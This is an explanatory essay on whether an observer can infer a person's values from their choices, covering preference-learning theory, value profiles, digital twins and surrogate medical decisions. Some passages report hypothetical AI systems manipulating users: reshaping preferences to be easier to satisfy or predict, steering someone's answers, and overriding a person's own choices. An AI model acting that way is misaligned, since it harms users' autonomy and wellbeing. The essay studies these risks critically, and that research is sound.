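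Any explanation can also be changed into one that gives the person the opposite wants but predicts the same behaviour. Negating the scores, and having the planner negate them again, is enough. If one explanation is that Martin wants to be healthy but is weak in the evening, the reversed one is that he wants to ruin his health, acts against that want every morning and acts on it every night. The reversed program is only a few characters longer, so a preference for short programs gives almost no reason to reject it.

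The sensible explanation can therefore at best roughly tie for simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann think it does worse, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of one shopper's choices would need a figure for each such bias. People also disagree about what is irrational, and the same person may judge differently if the questions come in another order. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. Even if they are wrong and the explanations only tie, we couldn't use simplicity to pick out the right one.

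The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But they would first have to decide what Martin wants and which of his choices are mistakes.

### Unlimited data

Even complete data about a person's choices might not solve the problem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined someone with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, much like the complete table of Ruth's answers. The task is only to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

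Machine learning usually rewards accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of Martin would choose cake every evening, as he does. Christiano writes that such a model takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To make better decisions than Martin, an AI system would need a way to identify which parts of his behaviour not to copy. A model of his mistakes would provide this, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

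Many error models assume that people tend to choose the better option and go wrong at random. If Martin made random mistakes one time in ten, the chance of his eating cake by mistake ten evenings in a row would be one in ten billion. An observer using this model would quickly conclude that he wants cake in the evening. Christiano accepts that simple models work for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. He also suspects that the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people hope to learn from studying values.

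It also isn't clear what a person who made no mistakes would be like. Economists often treat maximising expected utility as the standard of rational choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that people must meet this standard to be rational. If they are right, a choice that departs from it isn't necessarily a mistake.

The 2012 definition predicts preferences just as well despite this, but anyone who wants to separate values from mistakes must make an assumption they can't confirm by checking its predictions.

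### Keeping the whole pattern

One reply is to avoid sorting the choices into those that express values and those that don't. Martin refuses cake in the morning and eats it in the evening, and a file that contains the whole pattern captures his preferences about cake. The file can also record that he regrets the cake by bedtime, and that he would pay $5 in the morning to have it out of the house and $3 in the evening for a slice.

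This fits a good deal of psychology. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences work and describes them as layered. Immediate wants exist alongside practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and these can conflict. People also often plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one once they can have it immediately. On this view, Martin has both a craving and a resolution, and an observer can describe them without calling either a mistake.

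If we keep the whole pattern, the test still applies, because every claim in the file is about what Martin would choose or say. The file contains evidence his wife can use, but she still has to decide which of his wants to serve. She could compare the $5 with the $3 and get rid of the cake, but that would treat a dollar offered in the morning as equal to one offered in the evening. Someone who thinks Martin isn't himself in the evening would give the $3 less weight.

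### Using what people say about their own choices

Another reply is to ask Martin which of his choices he regards as mistakes. Treating his answer as decisive would be what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Such assumptions are about what people are likely to want, or what counts as a reasonable choice, and observation can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share some of them, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

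Even Martin's answer needs interpretation. If he says that he wishes he hadn't eaten the cake, a defender of the perverse explanation can reply that Martin always says the opposite of what he wishes. An observer who uses his answer has to assume, as most people would, that people usually mean what they say about their regrets.

Evidence about someone's thoughts may help identify their values when their behaviour doesn't. In a poker game that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same move. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she has, provided they could tell which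 of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

Armstrong later developed a programme for turning a person's conflicting preferences into one consistent set. It starts by treating the comparisons people make in their own thinking, such as "I'd be better off without that cake", as their basic preferences. He acknowledges that this is a normative assumption. The programme also uses *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as "I wish I didn't crave cake".

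*Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an early version of the programme, works through a similar conflict between eating bacon and staying slim. It gives each value a weight for how strongly the person holds it, and a score for how far it supports or opposes each thing they want. The total for each want is the sum of weight times score across the person's values.

Suppose Martin's value "I like cake" has a weight of 0.7 and fully supports eating cake, while "I want to be healthy" has a weight of 0.5 and fully supports refusing it. Eating the cake has the higher total, 0.7 to 0.5. But Martin also thinks that cravings shouldn't run his life, a value with a weight of 0.8 that opposes the wish for cake with a score of −0.5. This lowers the total for cake to 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3, so refusing it now has the higher total. Opposing a want in this way can reduce its total to zero but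 no further, because wishing not to crave cake isn't the same as wanting to avoid it.

The method can reverse what a count of Martin's evenings would suggest, and the grounds for doing so come from Martin himself. But it needs numbers for how strongly he holds each value, and small changes in them could change the result. Armstrong aimed for an adequate result, one that respects the person's strong values and avoids disasters, rather than the only correct one. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the procedure on a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and the exercise suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

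People's reports about themselves can also be wrong. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI help with email to what their choices implied. The correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for perfect disagreement, was only 0.113 among people who were comfortable with AI. It was −0.550 among those who were uncomfortable with it, so what they said they wanted tended to be the opposite of what their choices implied. Such a mismatch doesn't always mean that what people say is wrong, since what Martin says he wants is supposed to differ from what he does in the evening. But few people are tempted into accepting help with an email against their better judgement, so the likelier explanation here is that they didn't know what they wanted.

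A question can even create the preference it asks about. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives the example of a man who has never thought about liposuction. He will oppose it if someone introduces it as a way for lazy people to cheat, and support it if they introduce it as a way for efficient people to optimise. An AI system that asks the questions could steer him to whichever answer suits it. Armstrong proposes considering only futures in which the man's values develop without undue influence from the system, but he admits that he hasn't yet defined those futures exactly and that much depends on the definition.

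Some people would also reject any list of their values because they dislike a machine telling them what they want. A predictor could easily forecast that reaction, but it is less clear whether the reaction shows that the list is wrong.

A model of Martin's mistakes creates a further risk. If his wife is sure that he wants to be healthy and is merely weak in the evening, she can best serve that want by taking the decision away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that an AI system that tried to satisfy an irrational person's preferences as fully as possible would have reason to override that person's choices. They note that their model leaves out self-determination. A file on Martin should therefore include how he would feel about somebody else locking the cupboard, which may be very different from how he feels about locking it himself.

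### Choosing under better conditions

A third reply is to count as values only the preferences that the observer predicts a person would have if they were well informed and thinking carefully. The economist John Harsanyi proposed something like this in 1977. He defined a person's *true preferences* as the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

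The philosopher David Lewis gave a different version in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), where valuing something means wanting to want it. A drinker who wishes he had no craving for whisky therefore doesn't value it. For Lewis, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which meant imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, went further with *extrapolated volition*, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on people's extrapolated wishes where they agree.

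These accounts are simple to apply to Amir's case. His host can correct his mistake about the berries, offer the bowls again, and observe his informed choice as easily as his first one.

Martin's case is harder because he already knows that cake is bad for him. Harsanyi's requirement of a calm state of mind suggests asking him in the morning. Lewis's requirement of vivid imagination might be best met while Martin is eating cake, but Lewis would then ask what Martin wants to want, and Martin might still wish he didn't want the cake. In practice, someone has to decide what counts as a good state of mind for choosing, which is close to deciding in advance which of Martin's choices are mistakes.

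The more serious problem is that nobody can observe an ideal choice. Suppose two files on Martin each predict 95 per cent of his actual choices, but one predicts that he would give up cake if he knew everything relevant and thought about it perfectly, while the other predicts that he would eat it with a clear conscience. A tester could check both files against any number of held-back actual choices without learning which is right about the ideal one. Using ideal choices therefore loses an advantage of the 2012 definition, which let two people who disagreed about Ruth's values settle the matter by seeing what she chose.

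They lose only part of that advantage, because a tester can improve the conditions step by step. Suppose 50 of 100 cake eaters say they want to give up cake. After reading about sugar, 64 say so, and after a week to think about it, 66 do. The levelling off is some evidence that further thought would change few minds. If the figures had been 50, 64 and 41, the tester would have no reason to trust the last one more than the others. Even with a steady trend, an argument nobody has thought of could overturn the result, and the liposuction case suggests that the order of the arguments could matter too.

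Armstrong relies mostly on short hypothetical questions that barely disturb a person's ordinary state of mind, which keeps him closer to what can be observed. He allows some philosophical extrapolation, but warns that giving it more weight raises the risk of losing something the person cares about. Answers to short questions are easier to check, but they leave out changes of mind that would take months of thought. For a file on Martin, it seems reasonable to test his actual choices and any informed choices a tester can arrange, and to label anything else as extrapolation.

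### When the person changes

Preferences also change over time, for reasons that aren't mistakes. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older people focus more on close relationships. Hunger changes what people want within hours. Choosing can itself change a preference, because people often come to like an option more after picking it, especially if they had no strong view beforehand.

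For prediction, this only means a file needs a date or a description of how the person tends to change. It causes more trouble for someone who wants to act on the file. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Both requests express something she wanted at the time, and predicting both correctly doesn't show which one the assistant should obey.

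The assistant may also have caused the change. If a developer trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that makes her happier than constant reminders to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the person's reward function can change, partly because of what the system does. In their main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and after that each one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead and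 maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him.

They then compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing wants a system should satisfy, and found a flaw in each:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | It may pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| The wants the person ends up with | It permits any influence the person later approves of |
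| The wants the person started with | It may hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
| The wants the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve, and can still influence them |
| The wants at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | It may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's wants at the next step only | It can still influence people, for example with clickbait |
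| One set of wants chosen as correct | Someone has to make the choice |
| Whatever every possible version of the person prefers to inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues place extrapolated volition among the rules that choose one set of wants as correct. Even choosing the right set might not prevent unwelcome changes in the person. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life. A system that helped him become a poet would turn him into someone who wished it had not helped him.

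They leave open the possibility of helping. People help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of which wants should take priority, and an assistant might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

### When the predictor changes the person

Carroll and colleagues were concerned with systems that make people easier to satisfy. A system rewarded for accurate predictions has a similar incentive to make people easier to predict. Suppose a film service starts with no idea which of four kinds of film Ruth will watch, and she picks each equally often. Its average surprise is 2 bits. The service then fills her screen with thrillers for six months, until she picks a thriller 85 per cent of the time and each of the other kinds 5 per cent of the time. A predictor that knows these figures has an average surprise of about 0.85 bits. The service produced much of the pattern it now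 predicts, so the drop of 1.15 bits overstates how much it has learned about Ruth's tastes.

Her viewing records wouldn't show this. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. People choose media that suit them, and the media then influence their interests and therefore their next choices, though the cycle doesn't always escalate. The same can happen with an AI assistant, because a user's next request may partly depend on its last reply.

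Just telling people that a machine has predicted their choice can change what they choose. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran experiments based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

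In the first study, 41 per cent of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel decided the contents. The gap was larger in the second study, at 42 to 45 per cent compared with 15.3 per cent. No AI was actually predicting anything, so the belief alone produced the effect. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect in imagined scenarios, so the effect wasn't specific to AI.

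In another study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For some of them the supposed AI always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted both. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed and contained no information about anyone. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. The second box was empty in every round for that group, so anyone who took it alone got nothing, and much of the rise may simply reflect people learning to stop doing so. Either way, accuracy rose because people changed their choices, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the predictor was learning about them.

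Kanwal and Tran propose controlling influence directly by limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. They offer a framework but no experiment, and such a limit is hard to apply to one person. To know how far the film service has shifted Ruth's tastes, one would have to know what she would be watching without it. A ban on all influence would be too strict, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change what they want.

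The film service could give half of its new customers a plain alphabetical list and compare their choices with those of customers who get recommendations. If the two groups' tastes diverge, the recommendations are changing what people want. To test Ruth's file, a tester can finish it before the service starts recommending anything to her, then check whether it predicts the films she chooses from the plain list. If it does, the file contains information about Ruth that didn't come from the service's influence on her.

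## Measuring how well a person's preferences can be predicted

Suppose a predictor using Ruth's file correctly predicts eight of the ten films she chooses from the plain list. If most people would have chosen the same eight, the file may contain nothing about Ruth. The tester needs to measure how much more accurate the same predictor is with the file than without it.

The tester collects Ruth's choices and holds some out. The predictor then gets one kind of information about her, such as her age and job, a page on what she cares about, or her remaining choices. For each held-out choice, the predictor gives every option a probability, and the tester uses these probabilities to calculate the surprise of what Ruth chose. The tester then repeats this with a predictor that gets the questions but no information about Ruth. The difference between the two average surprises is the predictive information.

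Scoring a predictor's probabilities gives more information than scoring only its guesses. If one predictor gives the right film a 51 per cent chance and another gives it 99 per cent, both guess correctly, but their surprise is about 0.97 bits and 0.01 bits respectively.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined this difference exactly. Their opening example is an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. In standard information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But the messages don't help an officer who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to the prediction methods an observer can use.

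Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, adapted the definition to people who answer many different questions:

I_V(A → B | C) = H_V(B | ∅, C) − H_V(B | A, C)

A is the information about the person, B is the person's choice, and C is the question with its options. ∅ means that the predictor has no information about the person. V is the set of prediction methods the observer can use. H_V(B | A, C) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can reach given A and C, and H_V(B | ∅, C) is the lowest given C alone. The difference, I_V, is the *usable information* that A provides about B.

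Each term uses the best method for its own situation, which keeps the comparison fair. A program that has learned to rely on descriptions of people may predict unusually badly without one, which would make the description look more informative than it is. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by training one copy of a language model with information about people and another without it. They then test both on people who were in neither copy's training data.

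Suppose a predictor gives each of Ruth's actual choices a probability of 0.60 when it has no information about her, 0.80 when it has a *value profile* (a short description in ordinary language of what she values), and 0.85 when it has a list of her past choices. Its average surprise is log₂(1/0.60) = 0.737 bits with no information, 0.322 bits with the profile and 0.234 bits with the past choices. The profile therefore provides 0.737 − 0.322 = 0.415 bits, and the past choices provide 0.503. If someone wrote the profile using only those past choices, it kept 0.415/0.503, or about 83 per cent, of the usable information in them.

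The result depends on the predictor. If the profile is in Hungarian and the predictor reads only English, the profile provides zero bits of usable information. Translating it creates usable information without adding any facts about Ruth, whereas in standard information theory, processing can't add information. A profile could score above 100 per cent if the predictor were better at reading prose than at finding patterns in a list of choices. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that the result depends on the predictor's built-in biases as well as on how complex its methods can be.

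A better predictor doesn't always gain more from the same information. Adding methods to V can lower both terms of the formula, so the difference between them may go up or down. Ruth's sister and her lodger would gain different amounts of information from the same profile, so anyone who says how much information a profile contains has to name the predictor.

Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring A, so having A can't increase the best method's average surprise, though it can increase the surprise at a single choice. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a score for individual cases, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the information. Accurate information raised the surprise of Amir's host from one bit to 6.6, so the score in her case would be −5.6 bits.

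### The noise ceiling

People don't always make the same choice when asked again, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a question nine times out of ten and the other answer once, for no discoverable reason. A predictor who knows everything about her will be right 90 per cent of the time, with an average surprise of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Even odds give an average surprise of 1 bit, so information about Ruth can reduce it by at most 0.53 bits.

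Researchers usually estimate this limit, called the *noise ceiling*, by asking people the same questions twice and measuring how often their answers match. In the example, Ruth's two answers match if she gives the usual answer both times or the other answer both times, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. An ideal predictor could reach 90 per cent, so the noise ceiling isn't an absolute limit. But people may remember their first answers and repeat them, which raises the estimate.

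### How much a short profile keeps

Sorensen and colleagues tested value profiles on six sets of ratings:

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Opinion questions in the US | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Whether content is toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether content is hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
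| Prism | Which chatbot reply is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinion questions in the UK | 259 | 3,100 |

One language model, the *encoder*, read some of a rater's past answers and wrote a profile of the values that might explain them. A second model, the *decoder*, read the profile and gave probabilities for the same rater's other answers. Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder on half the raters, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. They didn't train the encoder, partly because training might have led it to write profiles that people couldn't understand.

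Past answers provided the most usable information, followed by profiles and then demographics. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the best profiles, which kept over 70 per cent of the usable information in the past answers on each of the four large datasets. Results from Prism and Habermas-Likert were too noisy for firm comparisons. Two smaller encoders wrote profiles that helped on three of the large datasets but not on DICES, so what a profile contains depends partly on which encoder writes it.

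Demographics helped little except on OpinionQA, where many questions are political and the demographics included political affiliation. On the other four datasets with demographic information, profiles provided more usable information than all the demographic facts together. The decoder usually predicted best when given both the profile and the demographics.

The 70 per cent figure is a share of the information this decoder could extract from past answers, not of everything there is to know about a rater. If the past answers provided only 0.1 bits, a profile that kept 70 per cent of that information would provide 0.07 bits. Sorensen and colleagues also treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a separate rater, so only three of the four large datasets involve people's preferences.

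Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the decoder was using the profiles as descriptions of values, which good predictions alone wouldn't show. They gave Gemini a question, two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, and asked it to match each profile to its answers. In one example, the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, and one profile put the collective good first while the other put individual liberty first. Gemini matched them correctly 80 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The decoder's probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70 per cent chance were right about 70 per cent of the time.

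The clustering experiment raises a doubt about how individual the profiles are. Sorensen and colleagues picked a few profiles and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted that rater's answers. On DICES, two profiles for all 160 raters kept 60 per cent of the usable information in the past answers. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity. On OpinionQA, two profiles kept 51 per cent, and they split the raters into a mostly liberal group and an almost entirely conservative one. On both datasets, eight profiles did about as well as a separate profile for each rater.

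On ValuePrism and Hatespeech-Kumar, clusters kept at least 20 per cent of the usable information but performed worse than individual profiles. Either people's values are more varied in those datasets, or the method failed to find the right groups. On the opinion survey, though, the decoder would mostly learn from Ruth's profile which of a few kinds of person she is.

These tests also don't check predictions under a new kind of condition. The decoder is trained on other raters' answers to a survey or rating task, then predicts a rater's remaining answers in that same task. It has therefore already learned much about how opinions on the topic correlate, and the profile only needs to indicate where Ruth falls among those raters.

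### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of this kind. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the test and the games.

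Park and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of information about each participant and asked it to answer as that person. They first used GPT-4o, but in a revised version of the study they used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. For predictions that used survey answers, they removed the question the model had to predict. These are the revised results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, where random guessing would get 35 per cent right:

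| Information about the participant | Accuracy | Accuracy as a share of retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph they wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
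| Both, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column divides each method's accuracy by the noise ceiling of 79.5 per cent, as researchers often do. This makes every method look impressive, including the one that gives everybody the same answer. The last column is more useful for judging a file on one person. Always predicting the most common answer is 59.3 per cent accurate, and this column shows how much of the gap between that figure and the ceiling each method closes. Demographics close almost none of it, and an interview closes half.

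Park and colleagues compared their retest with a separate estimate of how reliable the survey's questions are. Their participants were more consistent than the estimate implied on 108 of 131 shared questions, perhaps because some remembered their first answers. The ceiling of 79.5 per cent may therefore be somewhat too high, in which case the simulations came closer to the real limit than the table suggests.

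Some of the survey's questions are about work, family background, health and religion rather than preferences, and someone who has listened to a two-hour life story should do well on those. On 35 questions about facts and behaviour, accuracy was 80 per cent with the interview and 65 per cent with demographics. The difference was smaller on 67 questions about political attitudes and voting (67 per cent against 62) and on 30 questions about social and moral attitudes (65 per cent against 61). Weighting each group by its number of questions, about two thirds of the interview's advantage over demographics came from facts and self-descriptions, which make up only about a third of the questions.

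Survey answers predicted attitudes better than interviews did, and the two together reached 71 and 69 per cent on the two groups of attitude questions. But predicting from survey answers was an easier task, because a simulation can use someone's answers to other questions about abortion to predict their answer to one.

The predictions were almost as accurate with much less of the interview. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7 per cent, which preserved 91 per cent of the improvement over predictions from demographics. This is some evidence that Ruth's file could be short.

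The economic games are a harder test because participants' choices affected how much money they took home. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. With choices on a scale from 0 to 1, participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulations had an error of 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, so the extra information didn't help.

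The simulated players behaved more like people trying to maximise their earnings than the real players did. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money and reputation are involved. This is a serious gap for a definition of values that depends on what people choose. A file that predicts whether Ruth says generosity is important, but not whether she gives any money away, captures only some of her preferences.

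A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey, whichever kind of information it had, but it was not consistently more accurate on the games. Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it, but they report the failure on the games in the paper's abstract.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

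A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for building over 2,000 twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other matters. In a first test on held-out questions, the twins were 71.7 per cent accurate. When people were asked the same questions again, their answers matched their earlier ones about 82 per cent of the time, so the twins reached about 88 per cent of this noise ceiling.

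*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the twins with predictions from demographics, which the earlier test hadn't done. It covered 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Of the people invited from the original sample, 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 generated the twins' answers to the same questions.

Here accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers.

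| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographics might lead to a prediction of 3 for both, while the full information might lead to predictions of 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are one point off for each person, but the second set puts the two people in the right order.

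Even the improved correlation of 0.197 is low. A straight-line rule based on the twins' answers would explain about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information equals this share, apart from a scaling factor, when V contains only straight-line rules of a certain kind. The twins' answers therefore gave such a predictor very little information about how people differed.

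Their answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and often reflected facts that those people didn't know. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views.

Stronger models didn't solve this. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins could reproduce average results but revealed little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some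 scores, but not reliably enough to let researchers collect less data from people.

Wang and colleagues point out that matching an average doesn't require knowing anything about individuals. If someone shuffled the twins' answers so that Ruth's twin had Amir's answers and Amir's twin had somebody else's, the average and the spread would stay the same. So a simulation could predict an election result perfectly and still be wrong about how most people voted.

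The results from Park and colleagues look much better than those from Peng and colleagues, probably more because the tasks differed than because of the newer model, since interviews already helped GPT-4o. The General Social Survey covers many of the same subjects as the interviews and the other survey answers, while most of the twins' new tasks had little to do with the questions people had answered before. Park and colleagues warn that it wouldn't be worth collecting an interview about fashion to predict what someone thinks about exercise. In effect, the twins had to predict new kinds of condition, and they failed on most topics.

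### Relatives who predict a patient's choice

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Studies of how well relatives predict these choices predate language models by decades, and the relatives may have known the patient all their life. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed these studies of *surrogates*, the people who decide on a patient's behalf.

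The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imagined situations, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. In one of these, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation, and their surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers.

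*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin with legal authority, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't significantly improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* reports that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know what the patient would want after such discussions. The discussions may therefore make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

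Whether 68 per cent is good depends on how much the patients' answers vary. Another paper, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about emergency treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have done better. Across four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time, but the kappa score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was never above 0.18.

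*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. This is too strong as a summary of the reviews, since the average hides large differences between situations. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, accuracy ranged from 17 per cent in one situation to 97 per cent in another. On a question with two answers, 17 per cent is far below chance, so the surrogates probably shared a mistaken idea of what patients want in that situation.

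Relatives may also base their predictions partly on their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but couldn't entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept. A daughter who would try anything for a small chance of recovery may assume her father would too, even if she knows a great deal about what he enjoys and believes.

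In Matheis-Kraft's study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted the patient's preferences more accurately than those who hadn't. The study is small, but it offers some hope for a written file and suggests that the right kind of conversation might help where ordinary family discussions don't.

The noise ceiling is hard to estimate here. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. This doesn't put the ceiling at 70 per cent, because a patient who changes one answer may repeat all the others. Another problem is that predictions need to match the choice the patient would make once seriously ill. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that illness can change preferences radically and that nobody can check a prediction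 after the patient has lost the ability to decide.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that in 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a computer program to estimate what treatment a patient would want. They wanted to survey many people about their characteristics, attitudes and treatment preferences, then base the estimate on the answers of people similar to the patient. This method relies heavily on demographics and other group information, which did little to help the decoder and the digital twins predict individuals' preferences outside politics.

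*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* later proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing and other personal data. At the time, its authors knew of no such system that had been built or tested. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) argues that there is often no medically superior option, so the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

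*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that writing like a patient is a different task from predicting their medical choices. A model could imitate a man's emails perfectly without learning whether he would want a ventilator. The article accepts that the model could help if his writing included relevant statements, such as ones about his religion or how much risk he would take.

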